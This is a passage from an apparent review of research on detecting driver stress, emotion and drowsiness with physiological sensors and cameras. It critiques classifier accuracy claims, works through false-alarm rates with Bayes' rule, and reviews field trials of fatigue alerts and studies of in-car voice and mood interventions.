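But the labels depended only on road type, so they can't show that the program detected differences in stress on the same type of road. A driver who enjoyed the busy street still counted as highly stressed, and one who was furious on the highway counted as moderately stressed. A GPS receiver and a map could have labelled every segment correctly without body sensors.

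City driving also requires more steering and looking around than highway driving, and sitting with closed eyes requires neither. These differences can change muscle tension, breathing and heart rate without any change in emotion. The video check had the same weakness, because turning, stopping and head movements all counted as signs of stress.

In one drive, the route-based label was clearly wrong. The final rest period was labeled "low stress", but the driver badly needed a toilet and was visibly agitated. Healey and Picard use "stress" to mean only distress, though they note that some researchers distinguish it from "eustress", or good stress, such as joy. Their sensors could not directly tell the two apart.

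The 97% also came from testing on drivers whose data was used in training. Three drivers made 21 of the 27 original drives, and the test left out one segment at a time instead of one driver. Each drive included every condition twice, so for most test segments, the training data contained a similar segment from the same drive.

A second analysis compared the sensor readings with a second-by-second count of the signs of stress on video, smoothed over 100 seconds, instead of with the route labels. Across 16 drives, skin conductance followed this count most closely on average. Average heart rate followed it most closely in only one drive. Healey and Picard expected a real-time version to lag behind the driver's state by one to three minutes, which is too slow for controlling the car. They proposed using it to send phone calls to voicemail or simplify navigation prompts.

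### Stress detectors on unseen drivers

Later studies have tested people who were not in the training data, and the results are much weaker. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recorded heart activity, skin conductance, breathing and nose temperature in 31 people using a simulator. Participants first drove freely, then met planned stressors, including a crash, dense fog and a delivery van that kept stopping in front of them. They finished with a recovery period without stressors.

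Given one moment from the stressor phase and one from free driving, the classifier ranked the stressor moment as more stressful 77% of the time. It also ranked moments from the recovery period above free driving 80% of the time, although nothing stressful happened during recovery. The classifier was therefore partly tracking elapsed time. Some signals drift during any long recording. Skin conductance, for example, changes as the skin under an electrode gradually absorbs moisture. The Boston drives were better protected against this error because they began and ended with rest and covered each type of road twice.

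To remove the effect of time, Avramidis and colleagues compared moments 10 to 40 seconds after the start of a stressor with other moments in the same phase. Given one moment of each kind, the classifier now ranked them correctly 66% of the time using all the body sensors and 58% using heart signals alone. The 66% depended on scaling each signal with data from the entire free-driving and stressor phases, some of which a car wouldn't have yet. When the scaling used only the first minute of driving, the figure fell to 59%.

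Among the stressors, the delivery van produced the clearest response, while fog and sudden braking by other cars produced no reliable one. A second set of roadworks had less effect than the first, perhaps because drivers had got used to them. The labels recorded when a stressor occurred, not whether the driver felt stressed, so a weak response could mean either that the sensors missed the stress or that the driver felt little.

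In *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving*, Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues (2026) tried to detect stress in a driving simulator from heart rate, breathing and perspiration around the nose. They defined stress as texting while driving. Average heart rate differed between texting and normal driving by far more than chance would explain, but a classifier using all three signals was only 51% accurate on unseen drivers, no better than guessing.

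The signals may still be useful despite this result. The classifier worked with nine-second windows, which may be too short for a change in heart rate to develop. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was also almost exactly 50% in every round of testing, so it may have given nearly the same answer for every window. If so, the training failed, and another method might have been able to tell the classes apart.

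Video of the face was much more accurate, at 84%, and adding the body signals raised this to 87%. But people who text look down at a phone, and head position was among the features most closely linked to "stress". The camera may have detected texting itself, which would be useful for a distraction warning but is little evidence that it can detect stress.

### Asking drivers how they felt

In a University of Minnesota master's thesis, *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Emotional Arousal and Aggressive Driving*, Nahid (2025) tested the link between feelings and driving in everyday traffic. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 30 drove their own cars around Duluth for two weeks while wearing a wristband that measured heart rate and skin conductance. A device in the car's OBD-II port recorded acceleration and braking. After each trip, the drivers rated how happy, calm, stressed, tired and angry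 they had been.

Nahid then grouped the answers into two classes, "not aroused" for calm trips and "aroused" for happy, stressed, tired and angry ones. This gave each class enough examples but discarded the information needed to study anger. It also counted tired drivers as aroused, although tiredness usually means low arousal.

The best classifier was 65% accurate. Of the 116 trips, 66 were "not aroused", so always predicting "not aroused" would have been right 57% of the time. The classifier got about nine more trips right than that, and even this small advantage is probably overstated, because Nahid chose the number of features that gave the best accuracy in the same test and split the data by trip, so other trips by the same driver could appear in the training set.

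Each trip's aggressive-driving score measured how much of its acceleration or braking was harsh. A trip counted as aggressive if its score was worse than that driver's median. This adjusts for each driver's habits, but a gentle driver's slightly rougher trip could count as aggressive while a reckless driver's typical trip did not.

The thesis reports 70% accuracy for aggressive braking and concludes that such braking has a clear physiological signature. The other scores suggest otherwise. Suppose 70% of trips were not aggressive, and a program gave that answer every time:

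- Its precision would be 70% for "not aggressive" and 0% for "aggressive", an average of 35%.
- Its sensitivity would be 100% for "not aggressive" and 0% for "aggressive", an average of 50%.

For aggressive braking, Nahid's best classifiers had a precision of 35% and a sensitivity of 50%. If these are averages over the two classes, as seems likely, the classifiers probably identified none of the trips with aggressive braking. The scores for harsh acceleration show a similar pattern, which implies that always answering "not aggressive" would have been right about 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the best classifier.

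Drivers' own reports are not a dependable label for driving style either. Sysoev, Kos and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the Driving Style Based on the Users' Activity*, recorded 123 everyday trips by nine drivers in Slovenia. The drivers' ratings of their own style correlated at only 0.51 with a measure of harsh acceleration, braking and turning. The researchers attribute this to faulty memory and a wish to look good, though drivers may also have been considering behavior that an accelerometer doesn't measure, such as tailgating. The team had planned to study heart rate too, but dropped the data because the Bluetooth connection to the chest belts failed too often.

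### Personal models in a partly automated car

People's bodies react differently, so a model trained on one person might work where a general one fails. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four men in a Toyota Prius on public highways. The car steered, accelerated and braked by itself while the driver supervised. Personal models were 93% accurate on average, while models trained on the other three men were 54% accurate.

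The models classified the driver's awareness into four levels and did not classify stress or emotion. A co-pilot directed scenarios in which the driver looked away, took his hands off the wheel or faced an unexpected event. The wristband recorded arm movement as well as pulse, skin conductance and temperature, so a model could have learned where the driver's hands were in each scenario without learning much about his state of mind.

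Data leakage probably also inflated the 93%, because the researchers split overlapping windows at random. Neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data. With 70% of windows used for training, a typical test window had a 91% chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours was in the training set. Each man took part in only one session, so the study includes no test on a later day.

The 54% on unseen drivers is more informative. Always choosing a driver's most common level would have scored well below that, at roughly a third. The signals shared some pattern across these four men, but it may have come from arm movement.

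### Does the car need to know the emotion?

Reading emotions from the body would remain scientifically doubtful even with better sensors and larger studies. To infer anger from bodily signals, a system needs a pattern that usually appears when people are angry and rarely appears otherwise. Fear, joy, heat and exercise can all produce signals similar to those of anger, so the second condition isn't met. The first is doubtful too, because anger takes many forms. A driver might shout at someone who cut in, or sit in silent irritation behind a slow van, and the heart may not react the same way in both cases. More precise sensors would not remove this variation.

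Information about the situation can help. If another car has just cut in and the driver is holding down the horn, anger is a good guess. But most of the evidence then comes from the horn and the traffic, and heart rate adds little.

A car may not need to identify the driver's emotion. If high arousal makes a phone call harder to handle, the car can delay the call whether the driver is angry, frightened or delighted. Healey and Picard proposed something close to this, and a mistake would do little harm. Leaving the emotion unidentified may also matter legally, since some rules single out systems that infer emotions.

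Avramidis and colleagues found that, in the 16 participants with enough data, stressors that produced a stronger bodily response also tended to produce a larger change in steering variability, with a correlation of 0.42. A general measure of arousal might therefore help indicate how steadily a person is driving, even if it can't distinguish anger from fear.

However, the same event could have caused both changes. Steering around a stopped van involves more wheel movement and may also raise the driver's heart rate, so heart rate may not reveal any danger that the steering data doesn't already show. To detect risk, the car can measure speed, following distance and braking directly. A heart sensor would be worth adding only if it improved predictions of dangerous driving beyond what telemetry and a map allow, and none of these studies tested that.

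## How many alarms would be false in everyday driving?

In everyday driving, most alarms from a fairly accurate drowsiness detector would be false, because alert drivers far outnumber drowsy ones. Even if the detector misclassifies only a small share of alert drivers, those false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. The imbalance is smaller in experiments, where researchers keep people up all night so that a large share of the recordings contains drowsiness.

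The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV). It follows from Bayes' rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the driver is drowsy. The numerator counts correct alarms, and the denominator counts both correct and false alarms.

In a hypothetical example, a driver is drowsy in 1% of 10,000 five-minute windows (about 833 hours of driving), and the detector has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

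- Of the 100 drowsy windows, the detector flags 85 and misses 15.
- Of the 9,900 alert windows, it flags 495 and leaves 9,405 alone.

Only 85 of the 580 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. An alert driver gets a false alarm in one window out of 20, or roughly one every 100 minutes. In an experiment with equal numbers of drowsy and alert windows, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

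The alarm still carries information, since it raises the chance that the driver is drowsy from 1% to 15%. But the starting point is so low that even a large increase leaves the driver probably awake. The table shows the PPV for other combinations, with sensitivity fixed at 85%:

| Share of windows that are drowsy | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
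| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 8% | 46% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 46% | 90% |
| 5% | 31% | 47% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Time between false alarms for an alert driver | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 8 hours | 83 hours |

When drowsiness is rare, the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, a detector with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a PPV of 15%. Raising specificity to 99% triples the PPV, while raising sensitivity to 100% only increases it to 17%.

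If 1.57% of ordinary driving is drowsy, as estimated earlier, the PPV would be 21%. Surveys report the share of people affected rather than the share of five-minute driving windows, so their figures look much higher. *Drowsy Driving and Risk Behaviors* covers 92,102 people in ten US states and Puerto Rico, 4.0% of whom said they had fallen asleep while driving in the past 30 days. If each of them did so once, and respondents drove an hour a day on average, only one window in 9,000 contained sleep. A detector with the same error rates that detected only actual sleep would then be right about once in 530 alarms.

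Drowsiness is also more common at some hours than others. Seeing Machines' *Fatigue risk persists in commercial transport globally* (2025), a press release from a company that makes driver-monitoring cameras, reports that fatigue peaks between 3 and 5 a.m. in almost every region. If drivers were drowsy in one window in ten during those hours, 65% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. A car can therefore require stronger evidence before sounding an alarm at noon than at 4 a.m.

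The number of false alarms per hour also depends on how often a detector classifies the driver. Vicente and colleagues' detector classifies each minute with 98% specificity, so it would average 1.2 false alarms an hour for an alert driver. The example detector has a lower specificity but would give half as many false alarms, because it classifies the driver only every five minutes.

### Moving the threshold

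Many detectors produce a score and sound an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drowsy drivers. The next table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 windows. It assumes that scores in alert and drowsy driving follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to reproduce the example's 85% and 95%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
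|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 92 | 990 | 8% |
| 95% | 85% | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 99% | 64% | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 34% | 34 | 10 | 77% |

To make most of its alarms correct, this detector has to miss somewhere between a third and two thirds of the drowsy windows.

The table assumes more accurate heart-based detection than the 2021 road experiment achieved with consumer chest bands. The table's detector would rank a drowsy window above an alert one 97% of the time, compared with 76% in the experiment. If the scores for drowsy and alert windows follow bell curves that match the 76%, a specificity of 95% gives a sensitivity of about 26%, and one alarm in 20 would be correct.

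Some devices let the driver choose the threshold. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) evaluated a camera-based prototype with three settings. On the lowest, it gave a first alert when it had measured closed eyes for 10% of the past five minutes, or 30 seconds in total. The middle setting required 9% of three minutes, about 16 seconds, and the highest required 8% of one minute, less than five seconds. The highest setting could react much sooner, but a short run of errors could set it off. The device also counted any glance away from the road as closed eyes, so a few long looks at the mirrors could trigger an alert.

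### Errors that repeat within a drive

The same 95% specificity, which averages one false alarm every 100 minutes, can affect drivers very differently. If errors occurred at random, 71% of alert drivers would get at least one false alarm on a two-hour trip. At the other extreme, one driver in 20 could get an alarm in every window while the other 19 got none.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because windows from one drive are not independent. An irregular heartbeat, a loose strap or a bumpy road affects one window after another. This also makes test results less certain than the number of windows suggests. If 20 alert drivers supply 500 windows each, and errors in windows from the same driver have a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number of independent windows is:

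10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 196

If the measured specificity is 95%, the true specificity could then plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%. An alert driver would get a false alarm every hour at 92% and every four hours at 98%.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive windows in a row before the alarm sounds. If errors are independent, the chance of two false positives in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so an alert driver would get a false alarm about once every 33 hours. The chance of detecting a driver who is drowsy throughout both windows falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. At 1% prevalence, the PPV rises from 15% to 74%.

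Most of the improvement from requiring two positives in a row disappears if errors persist. If one false positive raises the chance of another in the next window from 5% to 50%, two in a row occur 2.5% of the time. The PPV is then only 23%, assuming the detector still catches 72% of drowsy drivers. Heavily overlapping windows make this worse, because the second window adds hardly any new evidence.

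Confirming an alarm over two full windows takes ten minutes, and even one window is too slow for a driver who nods off suddenly. A second sensor can confirm the alarm faster, provided its errors have different causes from the first sensor's.

### The US estimate for alcohol detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) faces the same problem with systems that would stop drunk people from driving, which US law requires it to regulate. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. NHTSA argues that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. These errors include stopping or restricting sober drivers and failing to stop impaired ones.

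The agency does not explain how it calculated its range, which looks too low. An error rate of 0.1% over 227 billion trips gives 227 million errors, or about 620,000 a day. Tens of millions would make sense if only a tenth of trips were in cars with the technology, or if accuracy were 99.99%.

The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involved an impaired driver. With 99.9% sensitivity and specificity, the result would be:

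- 126.9 million correct detections
- 226.9 million false detections
- 127,000 missed impaired drivers

Only about 36% of detections would be correct. This percentage depends heavily on the figure of 127 million impaired trips, which comes from a different year than the total trip count. If impaired trips were ten times as common, 85% of detections would be correct, although the number of false detections would barely change.

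NHTSA has not decided what accuracy to require, but it knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9%. A drowsiness detector has more chances to be wrong than an alcohol sensor, because it makes a new decision every few minutes, while an alcohol sensor could make just one before the car moves. But a false drowsiness alarm may be only a chime, whereas a false alcohol detection could leave a sober person unable to drive home.

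### False alarms in trucks and buses

Public false-alarm figures for production cars are scarce, so the best measurements come from commercial fleets. Blanco and colleagues evaluated a prototype that ran in working American trucks, in a field test that began in 2002. Because the camera worked poorly in daylight and with glasses, they looked only at stretches of at least half an hour in near darkness, at 35 mph (56 km/h) or more, with drivers who did not wear glasses.

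Even under these favourable conditions, the device recorded 74,638 alerts for 90 drivers. Reviewers checked 15,386 of them on video and judged 721 valid, or 4.7%. The team's data cover 4,151 days of driving that met the conditions, which makes about 18 alerts a day for each driver. If the checked alerts were typical, about 17 of the 18 were false. (Some drivers never heard theirs, because the device recorded alerts silently for comparison.)

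The rarity of drowsiness probably does not explain most of this, since truck drivers at night should be drowsy more often than the average motorist. The device measured eye closure badly. Its readings had a correlation of only 0.09 with a frame-by-frame count from video at the 294 moments when the researchers could compare the two.

The share of alerts that were valid also varied widely between drivers, so a fleet average would have been a poor guide to any one driver's experience. For 31 of the 90 drivers, the reviewers found no valid alerts. The median driver's share was 1.3%, and the highest was 41.7%. The team did not check for drowsiness in periods without alerts, so the device's sensitivity and specificity remain unknown. Cameras have improved greatly since then, and these numbers should not be applied to current ones.

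That study counted an alert as "valid" if slow eye closures had caused it, and another definition would have given a different count. In *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds*, a Virginia Tech study, measures checked against drivers' own KSS ratings detected 64% to 74% of drowsy cases, with false-alarm rates of 22% to 32%. Detection was better when the reference was a researcher's rating or eye closure, so some apparent false alarms may be cases in which the driver was sleepier than they realised. Taken at face value, though, even the best figures from both ranges, 74% detection and 22% false alarms, would give a PPV of about 3% at 1% prevalence.

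Some fleets now add a human check. Analysts at Seeing Machines review data and video of fatigue and distraction events before starting a response agreed with the fleet. In the year to September 2025, they verified more than 3 million such events over 3.7 billion kilometres, or about one every 1,200 kilometres. That total includes only verified events, so it can't be used to calculate how many alerts were false.

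A second check can be very effective because it uses different evidence. If an analyst confirmed 95% of the correct alarms in the first example and rejected 95% of the false ones, 81 correct and 25 false alarms would remain, and the PPV would rise from 15% to 77%. The check helps a fleet manager decide whether to call a driver, but it is less useful for a warning inside the cab, which has to sound before anybody has time to watch a video.

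Bus operators will face the same choice. According to the British Safety Council's *TfL to roll out anti-fatigue eye-tracking tech on London Buses*, Transport for London put fatigue detection into its June 2026 bus safety standard after trials on around 400 buses. The system will warn the driver by sound and vibration and alert the operator's control team almost immediately. The article gives no false-alarm rate, but at the 95% specificity of the earlier example, 400 buses running for eight hours each would produce about 1,900 false alarms a day, too many for staff to check in with the driver each time.

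### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth having

A low PPV does not by itself make a warning useless. A false chime costs an alert driver a moment's annoyance, while a driver who falls asleep without a warning may die or kill someone else. If B is the benefit of a correct alarm and C is the cost of a false one, an alarm does more good than harm on average when:

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

With a PPV of 15%, there are about six false alarms for every correct one, so a correct alarm has to do at least six times as much good as a false one does harm. That seems easy to achieve with a quiet chime. Similarly, most people accept that burnt toast will sometimes set off their smoke alarm because it will also warn them of a real fire.

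Crash data support the view that failing to detect drowsiness is dangerous. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an earlier notice about possible rules, NHTSA attributes at least 684 deaths in 2021 to drowsy driving and acknowledges that this may be an undercount. *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* identified drowsiness in 8.8–9.5% of crashes, using video from the project behind the 1.57% estimate. According to the AAA Foundation, trained reviewers checked frame by frame whether the driver's eyes were open in the last three minutes before each crash.

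Compared with the 1.57% for ordinary driving, those figures imply that an hour of drowsy driving carries roughly six times the crash risk of an alert hour. Drowsiness may not explain all of that difference, because people tend to be drowsy at night, when driving is riskier for other reasons.

But the benefit B depends on what the driver does next. If only one correct alarm in ten led a drowsy driver to stop, the average benefit would be a tenth as large, and the benefit of stopping would have to be about 58 times the harm C from a false alarm. C can also grow, because a driver who has heard many false alarms may ignore a correct one.

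False alarms matter more when the car intervenes instead of only warning the driver. At a PPV of 15%, if the car pulled over at every alarm, the driver would be alert in 85% of those stops. NHTSA notes that stopping a vehicle in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. A designer could use a low threshold for a chime and a much higher one for intervention. But at the strictest threshold in the table above, almost a quarter of interventions would still be mistaken, and the car would miss two thirds of the drowsy windows.

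## Do warnings make drivers safer, or distract them?

A warning can wake a driver who is nodding off, make drivers aware of their own state, or persuade them to stop and rest. It can also do harm. A message on a screen draws the eyes away from the road, a loud alarm can startle, and speech takes up attention that the driver may need at a busy junction. An angry driver may resent the correction. After repeated false alarms, people may ignore the system or switch it off.

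Even a correct alarm can do harm if it encourages a tired person to keep driving. Suppose an hour of drowsy driving carries six times the crash risk of an alert hour, as the crash data in the previous section imply, and an alarm cuts that risk by a quarter. Without the alarm, a driver who stops after one more drowsy hour faces 6 units of risk, where one unit is the risk of an alert hour. If the same driver trusts the alarm and continues for two hours, the total is 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 9 units. Driving 20 minutes beyond the first hour is enough to cancel the alarm's benefit.

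### Fatigue alerts in trucks

The most informative field data come from an Australian freight company that used driver-facing cameras in its trucks between 2011 and 2015. The system tracked the driver's eyelids and head position to detect signs of fatigue. It sent a three-second video of each suspected event to an analyst, who confirmed the event only if the driver's eyes had stayed closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

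During the first phase, the system recorded events silently. In the second, it also sounded an alarm and shook the driver's seat for four seconds. In the third, analysts also alerted the company, which could recommend a break or replace the driver. The data cover 342 trucks and about 1.1 million hours.

| | Silent recording | Alert in the cab | Alert in the cab and to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
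| Fatigue events per 1,000 driving hours | 56 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Average length of an event | 2.5 s | 2.3 s | 2.35 s |

After adjustment for driving time, the rate of fatigue events was 66% lower with the alert in the cab than in the silent phase, and 94% lower when the employer also heard about each event. Only 16 trucks supplied data for the silent phase, but comparing those trucks across all three phases gave similar reductions of 69% and 97%. The researchers had no data on crashes, near misses or drifting out of the lane.

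Waking drivers up probably explains little of this improvement. The alert sounds only after the system has detected an event, so it can't prevent the first event of a trip. Yet the share of trips with any event fell by about two thirds, while the events that still occurred were only about 0.2 seconds shorter. More likely, drivers slept more before work or took breaks earlier because they knew they would be caught. Other changes in how the company managed its drivers may also have helped. Some drivers may instead have learned to avoid detection, since certain sunglasses block the infrared light the camera uses.

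Seeing Machines, which makes the system, paid for the analysis, employed one of the researchers and ran the centre that verified the events. Two of the same researchers, Lenné and Fitzharris, had earlier found a 93% reduction in South Africa. Their 2016 paper, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 trucks from three companies over five months. The alerts went to both drivers and employers, so that result can't show how much the alarm in the cab achieved by itself.

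The 66% reduction is more relevant to private motorists than the 94%, because they have no dispatcher to phone them. Even 66% may be too optimistic for them, since the Australian company already tracked its trucks' position and speed and had a long-standing safety programme. Its drivers therefore had reasons to take an alarm seriously that private motorists don't have.

Many tired drivers also know they are tired. *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* reports interviews with 44 people in Australian trucking. Eight said they recognised their own fatigue when they became irritable, yawned, or struggled to change gear or stay in lane. Participants also often talked about financial losses and whether their business could survive. An alarm gives such a driver no new information and doesn't cover the cost of the delay if the driver stops.

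Freight News' *Driver fatigue demands multifaceted approach* reports on a researcher who began studying the problem after hauliers complained that fatigue monitors in their cabs weren't giving the results they wanted. He concluded that monitors need support from sensible schedules, education and changes in behaviour. NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report for the national truck regulator, similarly advises companies to work with drivers to introduce the technology instead of imposing it.

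All of these results concern fatigue monitoring in trucks, mostly with cameras, and they can't be assumed to apply to heart sensors. NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, describes a test of CardioWheel, a system that reads heart signals through the steering wheel. Drivers moved their hands so often that the system lost too much data to give a single heart-based fatigue alarm, even though their driving was visibly impaired.

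### The "cry wolf" effect

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one, or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The effect depends on more than the share of alarms that are correct. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which the driver can understand but doesn't need. If a wide vehicle strays into the driver's lane and moves back, a collision warning may be unnecessary, but its cause is obvious.

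They tested this distinction on 64 people in a driving simulator. Everyone met the same 17 situations during a 27-minute drive, and in five of them the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. One group had no warnings. A second heard accurate warnings for the five dangerous situations. A third heard warnings for all 17, including the 12 harmless ones. The fourth heard warnings for the five dangerous situations and 12 more when nothing was happening.

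| Type of system | Warnings | Share that signalled real danger | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 17 | 29% | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 17 | 29% | 2.5 |

The last two systems had the same positive predictive value, but drivers trusted the one with understandable errors much more and responded to it better. In the four dangerous situations that developed gradually, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often and slowed down more, while those who had heard random alarms were more likely to swerve. In the fifth situation, where a parked car suddenly pulled out, neither the presence nor the type of warning made a significant difference.

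Unreliable warnings could still be useful. Half of the drivers also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen, and these distracted drivers released the accelerator faster with any of the three warning systems than with none. But among drivers without the extra task, those with accurate warnings reacted more slowly than those with none, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the alarm. Crashes were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the experiment can't show which system was safest.

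Seventeen warnings in 27 minutes is also far more than most people would hear in a car. A field test that Lees and Lee cite recorded about one collision warning per 100 miles. Their experiment shows how people react to a short burst of bad alarms, but people may react differently to occasional ones over several years.

Drowsiness alarms are harder to understand than collision warnings. A driver can look through the windscreen for the cause of a collision warning but can't see a change in heart rate variability. A mistaken alarm based on heart data would therefore usually seem random, even if the signal had changed. Some correct alarms would seem random too, because sleepy people can misjudge their own state. Adding a reason, such as "two hours without a break", might make the alarm easier to accept, although Lees and Lee did not test explanations.

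Making warnings more reliable can create the opposite problem. In *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, Maltz and Shinar had 43 people drive a simulator while doing another task. Distracted drivers responded to the less reliable warnings by leaving a longer gap to the car in front, but drivers relied too much on the more reliable ones. A drowsy driver could likewise rely too much on the car to sound an alarm in time.

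Drivers who find an alarm annoying may switch it off, and the effect on safety depends on which drivers do. Suppose an alert cuts fatigue events by 66% among people who leave it on, and a third of drivers switch it off. If both groups drive drowsy equally often, the overall reduction is 44%. If the third who switch it off account for half of all drowsy driving, the reduction is 33%. With heart-based detection, people with irregular heartbeats would probably get the most false alarms and have the strongest reason to disable the system.

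### Sound, vibration, light or a suggested stop

Drivers can hear an alert wherever they are looking, even if their eyes are closed. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* cites a driving experiment in which sounds conveyed more urgency but were also more annoying. It cites another in which the most effective alert was a vibration in the part of the seat that matched the direction of a likely crash. A fatigue alert would lose this advantage because it has no direction to indicate, but drivers can still feel a vibration with their eyes shut.

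Drivers can't see a visual warning when their eyes are closed, and it may distract them when they are looking at the road. In that paper's experiment, visual feedback on people's performance slowed their responses. The touchscreen task that Lees and Lee used delayed drivers' reactions to a braking car by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 12 metres. In separate tests, the task drew about 25 glances a minute. Reading a short warning is much easier than that task, but choosing a rest area from a list on the screen might not be.

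A car can also start with a mild warning and make it stronger if the danger grows. In experiments with collision warnings, these graded alerts led to larger safety margins and fewer inappropriate reactions to nuisance warnings than a single strong alarm. People also trusted graded alerts more, and found seat vibration less annoying than other forms of alert.

Graded warnings should suit drowsiness even better because sleepiness often builds over many minutes. At the first weak signs, the car could mention a rest area 15 kilometres ahead, about eight minutes away at 110 km/h. It could wait to do this until the driver has finished a difficult merge. If the driver's eyes close, the warning can't wait, and a loud sound or strong vibration makes more sense than a sentence.

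Light can gradually make drivers more alert without giving a warning. *Multimodal in-vehicle lighting system increases daytime light exposure and alertness*, a study of truck drivers, found that lamps in the cab made them more alert in the Arctic winter. These drivers were short of daylight, so the lamps may do less for someone who is sleepy on a summer afternoon.

### Speaking to sad and angry drivers

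A car that detects a bad mood might try to improve it, or at least avoid making it worse. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) tested whether the car's voice should match the driver's mood. They showed 40 people about five minutes of either happy or upsetting video clips, then had them drive in a PlayStation racing game. A recorded "virtual passenger" made the same 36 remarks to everyone, using an energetic voice for half of each group and a subdued one for the other half. Drivers whose mood matched the voice averaged less than half as many accidents as the others and talked more to the virtual passenger.

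The result is less certain than the size of the difference suggests. Each combination of mood and voice had about ten drivers. The test statistic for accidents was 4.10, just below the 4.11 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with a group of this size, although the researchers report it as significant. The difference in how quickly drivers responded to a horn was not significant. Two of the four researchers worked for Toyota.

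The upset drivers were sad or disturbed, and the experiment did not try to make anyone angry. They were matched with a subdued voice, which could plausibly be soothing. The experiment did not test a voice matched to a furious driver, which would presumably sound furious too.

Matching would also require the car to recognise the driver's mood, which is hard to infer from heart signals. Suppose drivers average one accident when the car's voice matches their mood and two when it doesn't, and 90% of drivers are in a good mood. A car that always sounds energetic would match 90% of drivers, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 accidents. A car that adapts its voice using a detector with 80% accuracy would average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The adaptive voice would do slightly worse, even though its detector is better than most that researchers have tested on drivers outside the training data.

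The wording of a warning matters as well as its tone. UXPA Magazine describes another simulated driving test from Nass's laboratory, in which a voice told people that they were driving badly and should pay more attention. They resented this and drove worse, and a second warning made their driving worse still. When the voice told them to pull over, at least one driver became so angry that they crashed. Jonsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which messages about bad driving helped only if they attributed it to the driving environment rather than the driver. A message such as "This is a long, dull stretch, and there is a café in ten minutes" may therefore work better than "You are drowsy".

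Braun, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*, did include angry drivers. They asked 60 BMW employees to recall an experience that had made them very angry or very sad, and to retell it aloud while driving a simulator. Each person then tried four ways of improving their mood and one drive without any:

- Coloured light under the dashboard, purple-blue for anger and green-yellow for sadness.
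- An angry or sad face on the central screen.
- A voice that said the driver seemed distracted and offered to turn on the radio.
- An "empathic" voice that said it sometimes felt the same way and offered music.

People liked the empathic voice best and the face least, though 12 of the 60 participants disliked the empathic voice and 17 noticed no difference between the two voices. Anger and sadness fell most with the empathic voice, but its advantage was not statistically significant. Both emotions also faded during the drive without any intervention, so drivers may get much of the same benefit if the car waits before speaking.

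None of the four methods improved driving. The coloured light made it worse, increasing the variation in lane position. Among angry drivers, the variation reached 23 centimetres, close to the researchers' 25-centimetre threshold for unsafe driving. Heart rate didn't differ between angry and sad drivers or between the methods, so a car could not have used it to check whether a method had calmed the driver.

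Music on its own may be worth trying. In another simulator study, 18 people rated music that adapted to their emotions as the most effective way of influencing them, ahead of coloured light. They were rating how it felt, so the result doesn't show that the music made their driving safer.

Even a simple spoken reminder can add stress, depending on its style and pitch. In *Driving with voices*, 84 people in a simulator heard reminders in a casual or "frozen" style, and at a higher or lower pitch. The frozen style in the higher voice caused the most stress and mental load.

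### How distracting is a conversation?

A voice lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, which is its main advantage over a screen. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of 1.7 seconds or longer significantly raised the risk of a crash. At 110 km/h, a car covers 52 metres in 1.7 seconds. But talking takes mental effort. Jonsson and colleagues summarise earlier research in which drivers who used speech systems reacted more slowly and took more risks, though they also tended to slow down and leave more space.

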